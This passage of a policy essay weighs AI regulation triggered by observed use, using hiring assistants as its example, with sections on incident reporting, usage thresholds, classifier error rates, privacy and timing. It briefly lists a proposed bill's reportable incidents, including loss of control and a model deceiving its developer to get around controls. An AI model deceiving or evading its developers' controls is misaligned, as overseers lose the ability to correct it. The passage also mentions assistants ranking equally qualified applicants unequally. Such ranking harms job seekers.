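A rule triggered by observed use would depend on what people have done with a product. If a provider in good faith excluded hiring from its assistant's intended uses, but thousands of recruiters used it for hiring anyway, the provider would take on new duties, such as testing how the assistant ranks candidates or blocking it from ranking them.

This approach suits products that change after release. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the AI Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, an assumption that fits AI agents poorly. They also think regulators who check only intermittently lack the tools to oversee agents effectively.

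Incident reports are one possible source of evidence. The July FRONTIER bill would have required developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the values it learned in training, or their theft
- harm from a catastrophic risk that materialised
- loss of control
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

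Only the second necessarily involves harm, so the government could learn of many problems early. A similar rule for hiring could require a provider to report credible evidence that its assistant ranks equally qualified applicants differently. The rule would cover evidence from a researcher's experiment or an employer's complaint, but it would miss unfair shortlists that nobody examines.

A rule triggered by a usage threshold would not depend on complaints. The EU's Digital Services Act already applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They publish their user numbers every six months, and the extra duties begin four months after the Commission designates them. But this threshold counts all users, and very few of a popular assistant's users might be recruiters.

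The Council's 2022 exclusion clause, since abandoned, came closer to counting uses because it would have required providers to act on misuse, but it set no threshold and did not require them to look for misuse. A fuller rule might require every provider with more than a set number of users to sample conversations and estimate how many serve a listed purpose.

That estimate would be difficult for rare uses. Suppose a provider checks 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 really ask for a ranking of job applicants. Its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

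- Correct flags: 1,000 × 95% = 950
- False flags: 9,999,000 × 0.1% ≈ 10,000

More than nine in ten flags are wrong. If the provider knows both error rates exactly, it can subtract the expected mistakes and recover the true figure of 1,000. But if it assumes a false-positive rate of 0.10% when the actual rate is 0.11%, the same correction gives about 2,050. A provider near the threshold could fall on either side of it because of this error of one conversation in 10,000.

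The provider could reduce the error by having people read a sample of the flagged conversations, which would mean reading applicants' CVs. The applicants never agreed to that and may not know an assistant has their data. Many businesses would also object to a supplier reading their personnel files. An independent auditor could examine a small sample and report only totals, but would still have to read the files and might not be able to tell whether a shortlist was real, a classroom exercise or a jobseeker's attempt to guess how she compares with others.

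In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, based on research funded by Microsoft, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) start from the division of knowledge along the supply chain that Schnurr describes. They would keep the regulated user primarily responsible and give others duties according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Observed use fits this principle well, because a provider that learns its system is widely used for hiring knows something it did not know when it wrote its terms.

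An observed-use rule also comes too late for the first people affected. If the rule followed the Digital Services Act's timetable, a product that crossed the threshold just after one count might not be counted again for almost six months, and its duties would begin four months after that, even if the authority acted at once. Employers could fill thousands of vacancies in that time. Reed and colleagues consider retrospective supervision ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI, which can act before a human can intervene.

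The rule would also discourage providers from measuring how people use their products. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that duties triggered by a model's dangerous properties would discourage developers from investigating and disclosing those properties. Similarly, a company might stop publishing studies like Anthropic's on educators if doing so triggered costly duties. To prevent this, the law would have to require every large provider to measure use by a prescribed method, so that none could benefit from not knowing. It could also let providers that reported high use correct their products before facing penalties.

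Rules triggered by observed use don't work if no provider can see the use. An employer can download an open model and use it to rank 200 applicants on its own computers. The developer receives no conversations to sample, and the employer holds the only records of the ranking.
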